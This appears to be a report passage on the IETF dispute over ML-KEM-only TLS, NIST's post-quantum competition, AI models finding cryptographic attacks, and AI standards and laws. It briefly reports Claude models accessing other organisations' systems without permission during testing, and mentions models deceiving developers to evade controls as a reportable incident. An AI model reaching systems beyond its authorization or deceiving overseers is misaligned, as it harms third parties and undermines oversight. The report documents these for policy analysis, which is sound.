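The extra protection from X25519 also adds little data or computing time. The client's ML-KEM key takes 1,184 bytes and the server's ciphertext takes 1,088. X25519 adds 32 bytes to each, an increase of just under 3 percent. *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Lee, 2026), an opponent's appeal for support, puts the added computing time at under a millisecond.

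The reason for adopting ML-KEM is that q may one day be close to 1. Once quantum computers can routinely break X25519, the hybrid will be no safer than ML-KEM alone. It adds protection only until then, and nobody knows how long that will be.

Supporters pointed out that some buyers' rules require ML-KEM alone, and that a connection using one scheme is simpler to build and check than one using two. Most did not argue that ML-KEM alone was safer. Software such as OpenSSL already offered it, and the registry of TLS code numbers already listed it. Dukhovni (2026) argued in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that the RFC would only give people who had already chosen ML-KEM alone a stable description of how to use it. 3GPP, IEEE 802.11 (the Wi-Fi standards group) and O-RAN (an alliance for mobile network equipment) told the IETF that they wanted a text they could cite.

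Preuß Mattsson of Ericsson had a more practical reason. Some network devices still drop a connection if the client's first message does not fit in one packet, and he expected such devices to be around until at least 2030. The smallest version of ML-KEM has an 800-byte key, which fits, whereas the hybrid's 1,216 bytes often do not. He also pointed out that a hybrid with the smallest version would need only 832 bytes and would fit too. But the group had not specified one, and it would take years to reach widely used software. His objection was therefore mainly that a smaller hybrid would come too late, rather than to hybrids themselves.

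Opponents argued instead that the existing code numbers made an RFC unnecessary, because anyone could already use ML-KEM alone. They also expected buyers to treat an RFC as the IETF's approval, whatever disclaimers it contained.

#### What formal analysis could settle

Sardar asked the chairs to send the draft to the triage team. The existing proofs for TLS 1.3 in ProVerif, a program similar to Tamarin, relied on the symmetry of Diffie–Hellman, in which both sides do the same calculation. In ML-KEM the client and the server do different calculations, so the proofs did not apply to it. Sardar stressed that this did not make the draft insecure, but it meant someone had to write a new proof. The smaller change that had prompted the team's creation had been sent to it for review, but this draft had not.

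Nadim Kobeissi then updated the ProVerif model himself. The result supported earlier proofs that TLS stays secure if a sound key encapsulation mechanism replaces Diffie–Hellman, and confirmed that a hybrid stays secure if either half fails. Sardar accepted that his technical objections had been met, but Kobeissi continued to oppose publication.

The proof is consistent with both positions because it assumes that ML-KEM is secure, and the two camps disagreed about how far to rely on that assumption. The triage team could have produced the proof sooner and with less ill feeling, but doing so could not have ended the dispute.

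#### Three last calls and a series of appeals

The first working group last call ended in November 2025. Salowey (2025), in *Re: WG Last Call*, reported for the chairs that the largest number of participants wanted to publish the draft as it stood, a significant number wanted changes first, and a small but vocal number opposed publication. The chairs found no consensus and sent the draft back. In a second call in February 2026, about 25 people opposed publication and 21 supported it, by Sardar's count.

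In June the chairs tried again. In *WG Last Call*, Salowey (2026) listed the changes, including Kobeissi's model and a ban on reusing a key in several connections. The group had also agreed to mark X25519MLKEM768 as recommended in the registry and ML-KEM alone as N, which means that the IETF makes no statement on whether a scheme is suitable.

On 19 July Joseph Salowey declared rough consensus to publish. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. An official at the European Commission asked how they had reached that. Salowey replied that the messages were public, that rough consensus had no numerical threshold, and that the chairs would release no further analysis.

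Ivezic, a consultant who thinks publishing the draft was defensible, criticises this answer, and the criticism is fair. The chairs were entitled to judge the arguments without counting how many people took each side, but since they counted only some participants, they should have said how they chose them. Some participants worked for the NSA, and after Dual EC, a decision on cryptography that looked weaker needed an explanation that suspicious outsiders could check.

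When a server uses ML-KEM, alone or in the hybrid, the client recovers the exact random number that the server put in. Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that this gives the client the kind of raw output that an attack on Dual EC needs. The chairs agreed to add a warning to the text, and the warning cites the experiments by Checkoway and colleagues.

Meanwhile, Bernstein had been appealing since 2025. He argued that the chairs had declared consensus despite substantial opposition, and that the officials who heard his complaints discussed them in private and left the decision to one area director. The IESG (2025) answered his second appeal on 31 October. At the IESG's request, the area director, Paul Wouters, then re-examined the adoption call and agreed with the chairs. The IAB (2026) answered a further appeal in January and denied another on 30 June.

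In its June decision, the IAB found in Bernstein's favour on one point. Wouters's first description of the adoption call had not matched the record, though he later gave a more precise one. Wouters (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, forwarded the IAB's clarification that it had found no bad faith and had not overturned any consensus call. None of the appeals stopped the draft.

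The IETF-wide last call for *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) closed on 13 August 2026. By early November the draft was waiting for the RFC Editor, which means the IESG had approved it. It is due to appear as an Informational RFC. The draft tells implementers to weigh their own needs when choosing between ML-KEM alone and a hybrid, and refers them to the registry, where the IETF recommends only the hybrid.

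## The post-quantum competition and AI-found attacks, 2016 to 2026

The TLS dispute was ultimately about how far to trust ML-KEM, which NIST had chosen in a public competition. Both sides could cite the competition as evidence, because ML-KEM survived it but two other leading candidates were broken after years of study. In 2026 AI models also began to find attacks that human researchers had missed.

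### From 69 candidates to three standards

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer factor numbers and recover x from gˣ in practical time, which would break RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve schemes. No such machine is known to exist, but one may appear in the coming decade, according to *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the White House budget office. An eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists, so long-lived secrets need protection well before then.

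NIST's list of milestones, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, begins with a report in early 2016 and dates the call for entries to 20 December that year. NIST wanted replacements for both key exchange and signatures. It received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete, more than four times as many as it had accepted for AES. Researchers broke several within weeks. NIST kept 26 candidates in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020. Its *Workshops and Timeline* lists six public conferences between April 2018 and September 2025.

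In July 2022 NIST picked Kyber for key exchange, and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. It kept four more key-exchange candidates for a fourth round. On 13 August 2024 NIST (2024) released standards for three of the schemes it had picked, under new names, and encouraged administrators to start switching as soon as possible.

| Standard | Entered as | Purpose | Basis | Status in late October 2026 |
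|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM (FIPS 203) | Kyber | Key exchange | Structured lattices | Final |
| ML-DSA (FIPS 204) | Dilithium | Signatures | Structured lattices | Final |
| SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) | SPHINCS+ | Signatures | Hash functions | Final |
| FN-DSA (FIPS 206) | Falcon | Signatures | Structured lattices | No public draft |
| HQC | HQC | Key exchange | Error-correcting codes | No public draft |

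ML-KEM relies on a problem called learning with errors, which involves lattices, or regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions. Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers 3 and 5, and arithmetic is modulo 17. Twice the first number plus seven times the second is 41, which leaves a remainder of 7. The public key gives the answer as 8, with a small random error of 1. If the answers were exact, an attacker with enough equations could solve for the secret by ordinary algebra. But combining the equations also combines their errors, which soon grow large enough to hide the answer.

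ML-KEM-768, the middle version of ML-KEM, has 768 secret numbers. It groups them into three blocks of 256 and treats each block as a polynomial, so one multiplication produces 256 equations. The block length is called the degree, the number of blocks is called the rank, and the resulting grid is a module lattice. This structure keeps keys short. An ML-KEM-768 public key takes 1,184 bytes, compared with 15,632 for the similar version of FrodoKEM, an unstructured lattice scheme that NIST did not select. The structure might also help an attacker, which became a serious concern in November 2026.

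Three of the four winners in 2022 relied on structured lattices, so NIST looked for a backup based on different mathematics. In March 2025 it chose HQC over BIKE and Classic McEliece. NIST's *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection* describes this choice as the end of the phase that began in 2016. NIST planned to publish a draft standard in about a year and the final standard in 2027, but its list of milestones still showed no draft on 27 October 2026, more than 19 months after the selection.

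FN-DSA is also late. Its signatures are much shorter than ML-DSA's, but producing them requires floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to program safely because rounding can differ between processors. NIST's Ray Perlner said in 2025 that the draft was "basically written, awaiting approval" (Perlner, *FIPS 206 Status Update*). Meanwhile, NIST is choosing additional signature schemes in a separate contest, and nine candidates reached its third round in May 2026.

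### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists that NIST named in 2020. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many variables. Anyone can check a proposed solution, but finding one is supposed to require knowing how the designer built the equations. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (February 2022), Ward Beullens of IBM Research in Zurich recovered the private key from a public key for the smallest parameters of the second-round version. The attack took an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

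NIST kept SIKE as one of four candidates for the fourth round, but it was broken less than four weeks later. Each party's secret in SIKE was a map from one elliptic curve to another, called an isogeny. To agree on a key, each party also had to publish where its map sent certain points. On 30 July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that used those points and a theorem from 1997 to reconstruct the secret map piece by piece. The attack didn't need a quantum computer. One core of a 2013 server processor broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour and the largest in less than a day.

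Researchers had been able to study Rainbow for 17 years and the idea behind SIKE for 11. How much assurance those years provided depended on who had examined the schemes. The attack that broke SIKE used a theorem from a branch of geometry that few cryptographers knew, and David Jao, one of SIKE's designers, said afterwards that somebody could have noticed the attack at any time.

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), Bernstein found that researchers had since broken 48 percent of the 69 original submissions. He counted a submission as broken if a known attack on its smallest version was easier than breaking AES-128. The share was 36 percent among the submissions that NIST had advanced to the second round, so surviving a year of attacks and NIST's review was only a modest sign of safety.

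The competition exposed the flaws in both schemes before NIST had standardised either. But Rainbow had come within months of a possible selection, and Google and Cloudflare had already tested SIKE on real traffic in 2019, using it in a hybrid with X25519 for TLS connections. Anyone who recorded those connections can now break the SIKE half, but still needs a quantum computer or a new attack to break X25519.

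### The argument over Kyber-512

Most candidates did not fail as completely as SIKE. For the survivors, NIST had to estimate how much work the best attack would take. In October 2023, Bernstein accused NIST of getting this estimate badly wrong for Kyber-512, the smallest version of Kyber. NIST wanted every version to be at least as hard to break as AES-128. The best attacks on lattices use enormous amounts of memory, and NIST argued that the work of accessing it made Kyber-512 hard enough to break to meet that requirement.

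Bernstein objected that NIST had multiplied the work of computing by the work of memory access when it should have added them. Suppose an attack takes a million steps, each requiring 100 units of work for computing and 1,000 for memory access. The total is a million times 1,100, or 1.1 billion units. Multiplying all three numbers gives 100 billion, which is about 90 times too high. Bernstein was also suing NIST for records of the NSA's part in the competition, and suspected that the NSA had influenced the choice of Kyber.

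Dustin Moody, who leads the project at NIST, told New Scientist that he disagreed with the analysis, that the question had no scientifically certain answer and that Kyber-512 met the target. His reply did not address the arithmetic. But the dispute was over whether Kyber-512, the smallest version, fell somewhat short of AES-128, and nobody had described a practical attack. Moody also said that NIST recommended the next size up, as Kyber's designers did. Browsers use that size in X25519MLKEM768, so the dispute made little practical difference to them.

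### Deadlines for switching

ML-KEM spread quickly where a few companies control the software. Most web servers and browsers now support it, as do Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. For government systems, the US relied on a mandate. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), Executive Order 14412 of 22 June, set these dates:

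- By 31 December 2030, federal agencies must use post-quantum key exchange in their most important systems, which the government classes as "high value assets" or "high impact systems".
- By 31 December 2031, the same systems must use post-quantum signatures.
- By 19 December 2026, officials must propose a purchasing rule that would require covered contractors to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. They must also revise the validation programme to speed it up.

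Agencies replace key exchange first because attackers could record traffic today and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. A forged signature is useful only if someone still accepts it, so agencies have until quantum computers arrive to replace their signature schemes.

The order's two deadlines cover only the most important systems outside national security, though some reports described 2030 as the new deadline for the whole federal transition. Two days after the order, Vought, the budget director, issued instructions that give the remaining systems until 2035. Agencies had 120 days to submit a plan. They are to inventory their cryptography and plan the transition in 2026 and 2027, run trials in 2027 and 2028, move priority systems to the new key exchange by the end of 2030, and replace those systems' signatures in 2031.

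The plans had to follow NIST's transition guidance, but NIST published the final version on 27 October, five days after the plans were due, so agencies had to work from a 2024 draft. The final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve schemes at every approved key size after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). The guidance also confirms that products with hybrid key exchange can pass FIPS 140 validation. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports NIST's warning that the deadlines "leave little margin". Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare had set themselves an earlier deadline of 2029.

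The NSA oversees national security systems, and its deadline comes first. New purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The NSA specifies the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Few validated products contained either scheme in December 2026, so buyers will have little to choose from at first.

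### Crypto-agility

Vought also requires agencies to make their systems crypto-agile, so that they can replace a cryptographic scheme quickly without disrupting services. The transition to post-quantum schemes will probably not be the last. DES and A5/2 both stayed in use for years after researchers broke them because they were so hard to replace.

The memo's technical appendix describes how to build such a system. Programmers should keep the choice of algorithm in a configuration file rather than in the compiled program, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for new software. They should use libraries that accept new algorithms as plug-ins. Where possible, protocols should let two computers negotiate a scheme that both support, and systems that store keys have to handle old and new types of key together.

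An attacker could push GSM phones into using an old cipher, and algorithm negotiation can recreate that weakness. Vought therefore wants administrators to be able to restrict devices to acceptable algorithms.

A sensor or smart card with little memory may have no room for an ML-KEM-768 public key, which is 37 times as long as an X25519 key. In its advice of 2 December, the NSA tells operators to start by identifying equipment they cannot update and deciding what to do about it. An agency could also change a configuration file in a minute and then wait more than a year for a module containing the new scheme to pass FIPS 140 validation.

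### What AI models could break by July 2026

Agility matters more if attacks arrive faster, and language models have started to find attacks. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, July 2026) tested five models on 191 schemes. Of these, 183 were submissions to four NIST competitions, and almost all had lost: 15 from AES, 50 from SHA-3, 55 from a contest for small devices and 63 from the post-quantum contest. Old submissions make good test material because their weaknesses are real, not planted for a model to find.

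Each model received a scheme's source code and had to write a program that would win a security game against the scheme. A separate process held the keys and answered only the queries that the game allowed. The results were easy to check without human judges, by running the attack program against fresh keys. In games where a blind guess is right half the time, the program had to win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing achieves about once in 800 attempts.

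The researchers knew of practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. They could find none for most of the other 142, so they also made three weakened versions of each, for example with shorter keys or fewer rounds. The table gives the share of schemes that each model broke in at least one of two attempts.

| Schemes | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
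| Practical attack known | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Weakened: easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Weakened: medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Weakened: hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| No practical attack known, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

The first row partly measures memory, because the published attack may have been in a model's training data. The signature scheme AIMer provided a check on this, since the efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Some models still recovered the secret with their own methods, which were less powerful than the published attack.

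The last row also needs careful reading, because only two of the 14 schemes that the models together broke at full strength, SpoC and KINDI, had a flaw in the design itself. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had reported either flaw before. Of the other 12 attacks, ten exploited programming mistakes in the submitted code and two exploited gaps in a specification.

SpoC encrypts and authenticates messages on small devices. It loads the key into an internal state and normally scrambles that state first. One version skips this step if the message and its accompanying data are both empty. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently worked out that an attacker could recover the 128-bit key by requesting the encryption of one empty message and one single-block message. Together, the two outputs reveal the whole state after a single scrambling. Anyone can run the scrambling backwards, so the attacker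 can then read the key from the original state.

KINDI was a key-exchange candidate in the post-quantum competition. Such schemes usually re-encrypt the decrypted message to check that nobody has altered the ciphertext. KINDI's designers left this step out to save time and supplied a proof that the scheme was secure without it. In the proof, they claimed that only one ciphertext could lead to any given key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts could lead to the same key, and it recovered the private key by observing which alterations changed the result.

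Human reviewers had missed the mistake in KINDI's proof for more than eight years, probably because NIST eliminated the scheme in the first round and few people had a reason to keep studying it. A model can examine every candidate, including those that no expert finds interesting, which addresses Bernstein's complaint that competitions spread cryptanalysts too thinly. Organisers could run such tests before the first conference.

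In July, the models still fell well short of the best human work. None of them broke SIKE, although Castryck and Decru had published their attack four years earlier. The models usually identified the right weakness in a scheme but ran out of time before they had a working program.

### Anthropic's attack on module lattices

Four months later, unreleased Claude models produced a result on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Rumours then spread that an AI company had broken the internet's encryption. Twenty-one cryptographers from universities and industry announced a panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), to assess such discoveries. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the papers on 30 November.

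The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure of module lattices to solve certain problems on them. Earlier attacks mostly ignored this structure. For a fixed rank, the number of operations grows roughly as n^(c log n), where n is the degree and c is a constant. This quasi-polynomial growth is far slower than exponential growth. Doubling the degree from 256 to 512 would raise the security level in bits by only about 27 percent against the new algorithm, but would roughly double it against the earlier attacks.

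That describes what happens as lattices become very large, but at the sizes in use, the new algorithm is much worse than the old ones. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The new algorithm also gains its advantage as the degree grows, whereas ML-KEM keeps the degree at 256 and reaches its higher security levels by increasing the rank.

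CIRG nevertheless thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon. It is not yet clear whether they will make it possible to break real systems with fewer computing resources than the earlier attacks need, which is already far more than anyone has. Anthropic says it is somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run but still ranks them among the strongest public-key schemes available.

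Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice schemes, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured. Some of its other results strengthened the theory behind unstructured schemes. CIRG treats the failed attacks as meaningful evidence, but their value as evidence depends on how much effort went into them. The group therefore wants AI companies to report what they tried, which schemes they failed to break and how much work they spent on each.

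CIRG's other recommendations are practical:

- Continue moving to post-quantum schemes, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.
- Use the highest security level that each application can support.
- Combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, and build systems in which each scheme is easy to replace.
- Standardise more public-key schemes with diverse designs, even if they are less efficient.

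The advice is more favorable to hybrids than the government's was in June, when Vought called them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". Ryan, of the security firm Trail of Bits, recommended that people already using the standards do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys was a bigger danger than the attack.

The call for diverse designs is the most important of these recommendations. ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA all use the kind of structure that the new algorithm exploits, so one further advance could weaken all three. NIST has a finished alternative for signatures, SLH-DSA, but will have none for key exchange until it completes HQC. NIST had good reasons to prefer short keys and fast software in 2022, but the new algorithm makes the delay in completing HQC more serious.

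### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the affected schemes or explain the attacks. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

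Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. They had expected the move to take several years. The weaknesses are presumably in older public-key schemes, since the remedy is to replace them, but outsiders cannot tell which schemes or key sizes are affected.

The secrecy caused confusion. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their transition. Otto's report that day linked the advice to the lattice papers, the only recent discovery the public knew about. Three days later the companies revealed that the government had been referring to the withheld weaknesses. Until then, a reader could easily have concluded that the problem was in ML-KEM, the scheme the NSA was telling people to adopt.

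There is a strong case for withholding the details. A company can often repair a software flaw within days, but a flaw in the mathematics affects every product that uses the scheme, and replacing a widely used scheme takes years. Publishing an attack would also help people decrypt old traffic they had stored. And the main advice, to adopt the post-quantum standards, doesn't depend on the details, so people can start on it now.

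But by the same argument, secrecy can help only for a limited time. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledge that laboratories outside America are also doing this research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, withholding an attack gives defenders a head start of unknown length but does not prevent others from finding it.

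Withholding details of the weaknesses also harms defenders. An organisation that can't replace everything at once needs to know which schemes are weak, and how badly, to decide which systems to change first. Designers who don't know about a flaw may also repeat it in new schemes. This happened after IBM and the NSA began keeping differential cryptanalysis secret in 1974. Engineers at Japan's NTT published the cipher FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir later used differential cryptanalysis to break it. The companies have been more open than IBM and the NSA were, since they have at least announced that the weaknesses exist.

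Another problem is that the US government learned of the attacks before the people whose messages they may expose, and part of that government intercepts communications. Nothing in the statement suggests misuse, but after Dual EC, users in other countries have reason to want more than an assurance from the NSA and two American companies. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned schemes in current use. That makes the announcement more credible, although the agency belongs to a close ally and outside cryptographers still have nothing to examine.

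The companies are also tightening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards had already prevented Fluri and colleagues from testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. They could test Mythos 5 only because some of them worked with or for Anthropic. In earlier competitions, any researcher with a good idea could attack a candidate, so the organisers could treat a lack of reported attacks as weak evidence that the candidate was secure. That evidence is weaker if a few companies own the best tools and may not disclose the attacks they find.

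Withholding the attacks for a limited time seems justified, but the companies could do more to earn trust in the meantime. They could show the details to an independent panel with members from several countries, such as CIRG, and let it say publicly which schemes to replace first. They could publish a hash of their full report, which would reveal nothing now but would later prove what they knew and that they had not changed the report. They could also set a publication date, which the statement of 5 December does not give.

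## Standards for AI systems, 2017 to 2026

AES specifies what a product must compute, and anyone can check the result. Most AI standards that committees have written since 2017 instead cover how an organisation runs its AI work. They call for policies, risk assessments and records, but let the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. Lawmakers have mostly done the same in their rules for the largest AI developers.

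### The bodies and their documents

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. SC 42 has published documents on terminology, data quality and the robustness of neural networks, but its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how organisations manage AI. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records, audits itself and corrects what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation may leave some out if it gives reasons. Certification is voluntary. The organisation chooses and pays a commercial certification body, which inspects its records and interviews its staff.

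NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and suggests activities under each. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify its users.

The US and Britain each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the three as technical government bodies that test advanced models and help develop standards, but have no regulatory powers. The American institute, part of NIST, had $10 million and about a dozen staff, while Britain had committed about £100 million to its own. Critics worried that the institutes would duplicate the work of standards bodies and that their closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. In June 2025 the US government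 renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers let CAISI test their models under voluntary agreements.

The European Union gives standards more legal weight. Under its AI Act of 2024, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing these standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission wanted them by April 2025, but the committee missed that date. The duties were due to start in August 2026, which would have left companies to interpret the law without the standards. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

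Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that developers of these models can use to show compliance until standards exist. Signing the code is voluntary, but the law behind it also binds developers who don't sign. The code's safety chapter covers only the most powerful models. Signatories have to evaluate these models for several listed risks, including loss of human control, and define in advance what level of each risk they will accept.

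### A management clause and a cipher specification

Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set up a process for assessing AI risks, designed so that repeated assessments give consistent, valid and comparable results. The organisation must estimate the likelihood and consequences of each risk and compare them with criteria it has written itself.

FIPS 197, the AES standard, specifies the exact output for every key and block of data. A student with a laptop can run the known-answer tests without the vendor's help.

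An auditor can check conformity with clause 6.1.2 only from inside the company, by reading its procedure and looking for records that staff followed it. Two companies using different criteria could assess the same model, one deciding that it was too dangerous to release and the other that it was acceptable, and both could conform to the standard.

ISO/IEC 27001, a management standard for information security, requires an organisation to define rules for using cryptography but does not choose a cipher. That works reasonably well because the organisation's rules can require AES in a validated module. A developer following ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable specification to cite when it writes a rule about aligning its models.

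### Laws, fines and promises

The main documents differ in whom they bind and who checks.

| Document | Whom it binds | From when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | December 2023 | Commercial certification bodies |
| NIST's risk framework | Nobody | January 2023 | Nobody |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Mainly companies that supply or use them | December 2027 or August 2028 | Often the supplier itself, with national authorities overseeing |
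| EU rules for general-purpose models | Their developers | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly large developers of frontier models | January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | January 2027 | State officials |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors |
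| White House accord | Six signatories, by promise only | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 | Auditors the companies hire |

The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and takes national and international standards into account. It must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, including any in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The law does not require an outside audit.

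New York's law is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

The federal government has preferred agreements. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

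1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives everyone's reports.

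The accord followed several cases in which models had reached outside systems during testing. Anthropic had reported four of these cases, in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

It also contained no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December, each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it was to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. They set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company can meet the December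 deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

The accord also does not define who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the main risks out of the assessment. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. Vendors also choose and pay their own laboratories in FIPS 140 testing, but those laboratories are subject to accreditation and government review, neither of which the accord provides.

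### Who sets the pass mark

None of the documents in the table specifies an alignment method or a score that a model must reach to count as aligned. The accord calls for companies to monitor alignment but does not define it or specify how to measure it. The EU code lists loss of control as a risk to evaluate, but developers choose the level at which they would have to act. SB 53 likewise requires developers to describe their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. SC 42's work on the robustness of neural networks is more technical, but a model that is very robust, meaning that small changes to its input do not greatly change its output, could still pursue the wrong goal.

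Specialists regard the missing specifications as a problem. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities* (2026), asking about protecting AI systems and controlling what they do. Protocols for auditing AI companies and their systems ranked seventh in importance. Specifications for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The paper also recommends technical standards with measurable baselines. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells red-teaming and audits, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations. RAND, a research organisation, had independent reviewers check for bias.

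### Differential privacy and SP 800-226

Differential privacy is the closest existing case. It is a mathematical guarantee about what published statistics, or a trained model, can reveal about any one person in the underlying data. Researchers defined it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau, Apple and Google have used it. NIST issued official guidance on it in March 2025 with Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues.

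The definition compares two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ only in one person's data. An analysis M, which includes some randomness, satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes S,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0 the data has no effect, and larger values allow a larger one.

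Suppose a researcher asks an embarrassing survey question. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A respondent says "yes" with probability 3/4 if that is their true answer and 1/4 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A single "yes" proves little about the person who gave it, but the researcher knows how much noise the coins add. If 40 percent of a large sample say "yes", the true share is about 30 percent.

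The guarantee works much like a security game. An attacker sees the output and has to decide whether a particular person's data went into it. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, set out the standard limit on the attacker's success. If α is the chance of wrongly deciding that an absent person is present, the chance of correctly detecting a person who is present is at most the smaller of e^ε × α and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − α). With α at 5 percent, this gives:

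| ε | Highest possible chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 10 | more than 99.99% |

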